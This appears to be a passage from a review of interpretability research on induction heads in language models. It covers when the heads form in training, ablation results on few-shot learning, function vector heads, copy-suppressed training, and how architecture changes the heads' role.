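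These samples were spread evenly over training, not clustered around the phase change. Influential samples from earlier or later in training also worked better than random ones when the team put them into the window in which the heads form. Induction scores kept rising even when the team masked a random 95% of the samples in the window, so that those samples no longer affected the weights. The batch-size formula makes this less surprising, since a batch one twentieth the size needs only about three times as many updates.

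Chen and colleagues conclude that progress accumulates steadily until the number of training tokens reaches a critical threshold. Steady accumulation fits the toy calculation, where s jumps without any outside change. But the threshold can't be a fixed number of tokens, because Aoyama and colleagues' results show that it depends on batch and context size.

The in-context learning score also improved when the heads formed faster and worsened when they formed more slowly. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, which overstates the result because repetitive text may also teach a model other ways to use context. They acknowledge that hidden confounders are possible.

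In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) intervened on individual tokens instead of whole samples. Their model had two attention layers, no MLP layers and 3 million parameters. They estimated how each token in the training data affected each head, and used these estimates to find tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the context. They then multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each weight.

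A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and match prefixes more strongly. Models with unchanged weights usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. Previous-token heads responded similarly, which suggests that they get much of their gradient from induction. This is the closest evidence from a language model for the mutual dependence that the toy calculation assumes, though the model was very small. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters with copying suppressed, to study when few-shot learning that doesn't rely on copying emerges relative to the phase change.

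### Does the 2022 window hold in newer models?

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined saved snapshots of three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B was trained on The Pile, and Xu lists OLMo 1B and OLMoE as trained on the web dataset DCLM. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only some of its parameters for each token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct token at least 50 times as much as to the average other position.

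The study also tracked attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the text. The table gives the number of training tokens at the first snapshot that met each condition.

| Model | Earliest snapshot | At least three induction heads | At least half of all heads are sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion |
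| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion |

By these snapshots, the number of induction heads had roughly reached its final level. The figures of 20 to 23 billion tokens for the two DCLM models are only upper limits, so they don't show that the first heads formed after the 2022 window of 2.5 to 5 billion. OLMoE already had its induction heads in the earliest public snapshot, and two of OLMo's three final heads had passed the test by 10 billion tokens. Both models could therefore have formed their first induction heads within the window. The main Pythia series has no snapshot between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and a separate check at about 2.1 billion found a head with a ratio of 125, so Pythia is also compatible with the window. The differences between the models may reflect the spacing of the snapshots or the architecture as much as the dataset.

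In OLMo and OLMoE, induction heads and attention sinks formed too far apart for the spacing between snapshots to explain the gap. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks jumped from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, long after the induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, the share rose gradually. Pythia's sinks began to appear in the same snapshot as its induction heads, so their order is unclear. Xu presents the separation as a refinement of the 2022 account. Olsson and colleagues had not claimed that sinks were part of the phase change, so the result is mainly a reason not to treat every abrupt change in attention as the same event.

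The set of heads responsible for induction changed after it first formed. Xu compared the first group of heads to pass the test with the final group in each model. Of the heads in at least one group, only about a third were in both. Each model was trained only once, so which heads were involved may be due to chance.

Some of the heads that stopped passing the test had become attention sinks, and removing them from the finished model made little difference. One OLMoE head switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, and its induction ratio fell from 156 to 1. Removing it still lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large drop given that the intact models scored only about 4 to 5%. The circuit therefore still depended on a head that no longer passed the test for induction heads.

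## How much in-context learning in larger models depends on induction heads?

The 2022 ablations covered only small models and measured the in-context learning score. Researchers have since removed induction heads from models with up to 70 billion parameters and mostly measured few-shot accuracy. Induction heads can look essential or nearly irrelevant, depending on the measure, the task and which other heads the researchers remove with them.

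### The case for a large role

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They replaced each head's output with its average and, for comparison, did the same to random heads from the same layers.

In one task, the label is "Foo" if a four-letter sequence repeats a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. In another, "Foo" means a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" means a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The labels have no meaning of their own, so the model must learn them from the examples, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention that only stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed a similar token. The table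 gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples.

| Intervention | Letter patterns | Word categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Ablate top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 97.3% |
| Ablate random 1% | 85.9% | 99.3% |
| Ablate top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 58.7% | 82.2% |
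| Ablate random 3% | 79.7% | 98.3% |

Removing 1% of the heads, about ten, lowered performance on letter patterns by 32 points. Removing 3% lowered it by 40 points on letter patterns and 30 on word categories. Blocking only the induction pattern in those heads lowered it by 33 and 17 points, so much of the loss on word categories seems to come from something else these heads do. On ordinary language tasks, removing heads brought few-shot accuracy close to the accuracy with no examples.

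Models depend most on induction heads in tasks that consist entirely of in-context patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance on synthetic token sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse.

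In earlier work on a larger model, the 66-billion-parameter OPT-66B, Bansal and colleagues (2023) removed up to 70% of the attention heads with little loss in performance on various tasks. The heads that mattered for few-shot accuracy overlapped to some degree with those that scored high on prefix matching. But, as Crosbie and Shutova point out, Bansal and colleagues did not directly test how much the induction heads contributed.

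In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of disabling induction heads in Llama-2-70B, using classification tasks with eight examples. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 2.5% when they zeroed the top 10% of induction heads, but only to 79.1% when they zeroed as many random heads. Llama-2-70B appears to be the largest model on which anyone has published a causal test of induction heads.

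The drop is less informative than it looks because the model had mostly stopped answering with labels. Guessing among them would score far above 2.5%. A simple classifier could still separate the classes about as well as before using the model's internal vectors, so the ablation mainly removed the link between the class information in those vectors and the words the model should answer with.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues picked the heads that attended most to the example labels in the test prompts, which is a looser criterion than prefix matching on random tokens. Adding these heads' outputs to the model's computation on prompts with no examples raised accuracy substantially. Function vector heads have the same effect, so the ablation may have removed them as well as induction heads.

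### Function vector heads and the confound

Hendel et al. (2023) and Todd et al. (2024) independently found that models condense the examples in a prompt into a vector that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's computation makes the model perform the task without any examples. The heads that produce the vector are called function vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, looked for these heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each task, they took prompts with ten worked examples and averaged each head's output over them. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "small" instead of "cold". Finally, they ran the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured how much this helped:

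`function vector score = P(correct answer, with replacement) − P(correct answer, without)`

A high score means this head's output restores some of the information that shuffling destroyed. A head that only copies should score low, because its average output over many prompts doesn't contain the answer to any particular one.

Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function vector score in twelve models. The two sets didn't overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads rank about as high on the function vector score. Ablating the top 10% of heads by induction score in such a model would therefore remove many of the strongest function vector heads too. If few-shot accuracy then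 fell, losing either kind of head could be the reason.

Yin and Steinhardt separated the effects of induction heads and function vector heads through "ablation with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function vector heads still lowered it sharply, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects.

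The confound probably doesn't explain all of Crosbie and Shutova's result. The strongest induction heads are rarely also the strongest function vector heads, so removing only the top 1% of heads by prefix matching should spare most function vector heads. The difference in tasks may matter more, because recognising "X H X H" is close to what an induction head does, whereas Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 natural-language tasks.

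Exclusion also has a weakness, because sparing a head that does both jobs preserves its induction behaviour, which might compensate for the induction heads that were removed. The result is therefore good evidence that function vector heads matter more for few-shot accuracy, but weaker evidence that induction contributes nothing.

The ranking reversed for the in-context learning score. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads lowered this score more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from the 2022 paper's mainly because the two papers used different measures.

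### Do function vector heads need induction heads first?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed from a function vector head into an induction head.

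This led Yin and Steinhardt to conjecture that a model first learns simple matching and copying, then turns some of its induction heads into more useful function vector heads. Induction heads would then be important for few-shot learning even if the finished model no longer needed them. But the conjecture doesn't explain why some function vector heads never had high induction scores. Another possible explanation is that the heads perform both functions throughout, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. That doesn't easily explain, though, why removing function vector heads with low induction scores does so much damage.

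Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form. Kerem Şahin and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. Their method, HAPAX, removes the incentive to copy instead of suppressing the heads directly. When a pair of adjacent tokens repeats in the context, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count towards the loss. In "blue cat sat blue cat", the second "cat" doesn't count, but the second "blue" does, because "sat blue" is a new pair. The model still reads every token, but the rule excluded 31.7% of the training tokens from the loss.

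The team trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. The HAPAX model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, and there was no phase change.

Masking also leaves the model with fewer tokens to learn from, so the team trained a third model for 5,000 steps with the same number of tokens masked at random. At that point, it repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's poor copying therefore depends on which tokens the rule masks, not just how many.

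Şahin and colleagues then tested 34 abstractive tasks, in which the model must produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. They therefore ran each test again with the target answer excluded from the examples. The table gives average accuracy with five examples.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded |
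|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling rules and counting (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All (34) | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The HAPAX model's lead in the last column exaggerates its advantage. With the target excluded, every answer in the examples is wrong for the new question, so a tendency to copy lowers accuracy. On a sentiment task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer comparison because exclusion hardly changes them. HAPAX is somewhat ahead there too, so weaker copying did not prevent abstractive few-shot learning.

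Performance was much worse with HAPAX on extractive tasks, whose answer is in the prompt. Accuracy at picking the first of three words was 94.9% in the ordinary model and 19.1% with HAPAX.

The experiment doesn't show what happens without any induction, because the HAPAX model still repeated random sequences about a third as well as the ordinary model at the end of training, better than it had at step 5,000. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads form for other reasons, and that later heads can then match prefixes without a direct incentive. When the team penalised the attention pattern itself, the model learned to fetch the same information from a neighbouring position and kept copying.

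A stricter version of HAPAX also treats tokens with similar embeddings as repeats. It reduced copying by 89%, but abstractive accuracy dropped to 10.9%, or 12.8% with the target excluded. This version masked 52.5% of the tokens, so the model may have had too little to learn from. Still, nobody has yet shown that abstractive learning remains intact when induction is almost gone.

The main comparison used one training run per model. Two further seeds, run on different hardware, and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar patterns. In that pair, HAPAX reached 25.2% against the other model's 23.0% normally, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the target excluded. These are small models with low accuracies, and harder abilities that emerge only in larger models could develop differently.

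At this scale, the results rule out the strongest form of the precursor idea, which is that a model needs a sudden burst of strong induction heads before it can learn abstractive tasks. Function vector heads still formed under HAPAX, and removing them still lowered abstractive accuracy. In the two extra seeds, abstractive accuracy began to rise at about step 3,000 with or without HAPAX.

It remains plausible that ordinary training builds function vector heads out of induction heads because the induction heads already exist, which is a weaker claim. The trained models also differ in how much they depend on the induction circuit. Removing just the two strongest previous-token heads brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero but did less damage to the HAPAX model. Ordinary models may therefore rely on a circuit they could have learned to work without.

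### What the in-context learning score measures

The HAPAX model also had a poor in-context learning score, which worsened over training even as the model learned abstractive tasks. This is partly a result of the training method, because the score includes repeated text that HAPAX never trains the model to predict.

The ordinary model provides better evidence. Şahin and colleagues recalculated its score using only texts where copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared, and the score was statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. The jump that marks the phase change therefore seems to come mostly from copying repeated text.

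Olsson and colleagues chose this score to avoid relying on a selection of tasks, but it still depends on what is common in the training text. Nearly a third of the tokens in this dataset complete a pair that has already occurred. The claim about induction heads holds up fairly well under the 2022 paper's definition of in-context learning, but that definition covers much less than people usually mean by the term.

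This limitation also applies to the training-data experiments of Chen and colleagues, who measured in-context learning by loss. Their result is consistent with the HAPAX findings but provides little evidence about few-shot accuracy.

### Copying words instead of tokens

The 2022 paper's broader claim relied on "fuzzy" induction, in which heads match and copy by meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to test whether the heads that copy literally are also the ones that copy meanings.

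Feucht and colleagues tested heads using words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains random tokens, then the word, then the same random tokens again, so "w" should come next. They took a head's output at this point and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was unrelated. If this raised the probability of "ax", the token after "w", the head was probably carrying the whole word and not just the next token. They call such heads concept induction heads. To find token induction heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

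There was little overlap between the strongest token heads and the strongest concept heads, and the two scores were uncorrelated. Token heads attend to the next token to be copied, whereas concept heads tend to attend to the end of the next word, where the model is more likely to store the word's meaning.

In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept heads hurt performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Ablating token heads ruined the copying of nonsense tokens but left the tasks based on meaning intact. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, so both kinds of head can copy them. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, but the results of ablating token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

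Without its top 32 token heads, a model asked to repeat a text sometimes paraphrased it. For example, Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

These findings support the idea that models match and copy by meaning, but they weaken the claim that induction heads are responsible. Heads that a test on random tokens would miss do most of this matching and copying. The heads that copy tokens and the heads that work with meaning aren't completely separate, though. One head in Llama-2-7B ranked third for token copying and also attended strongly to word endings, much like the translating head that Olsson and colleagues found. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads started out as token heads, which is similar to how many function vector heads develop. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

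### Architecture and position in the text

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it gets its layers. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Ferdinand Kapl and colleagues compared three models in a 3-billion-parameter setup. One was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. A "grown" model started with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them until it had 36. A "looped" model ran the same block of eight layers twice, which gave it fewer parameters. Each had one training run on the same 100 billion tokens.

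Growing a model multiplies its induction heads. The 12 strongest in the grown model came from only four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of the 12 came from just two. Kapl and colleagues then used ablation with exclusion. When they removed a large enough share of induction heads, few-shot performance and the in-context learning score both fell further in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In all three models, function vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance.

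The relative importance of the two kinds of head also changed with position in the text. When the team removed 9% of heads, the damage from losing function vector heads levelled off after the early tokens, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing. The 2022 paper's argument from the mechanism predicts this growth. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function vector heads for predicting later tokens, but in the ordinary model function vector heads remained more important throughout the 4,096-token context.
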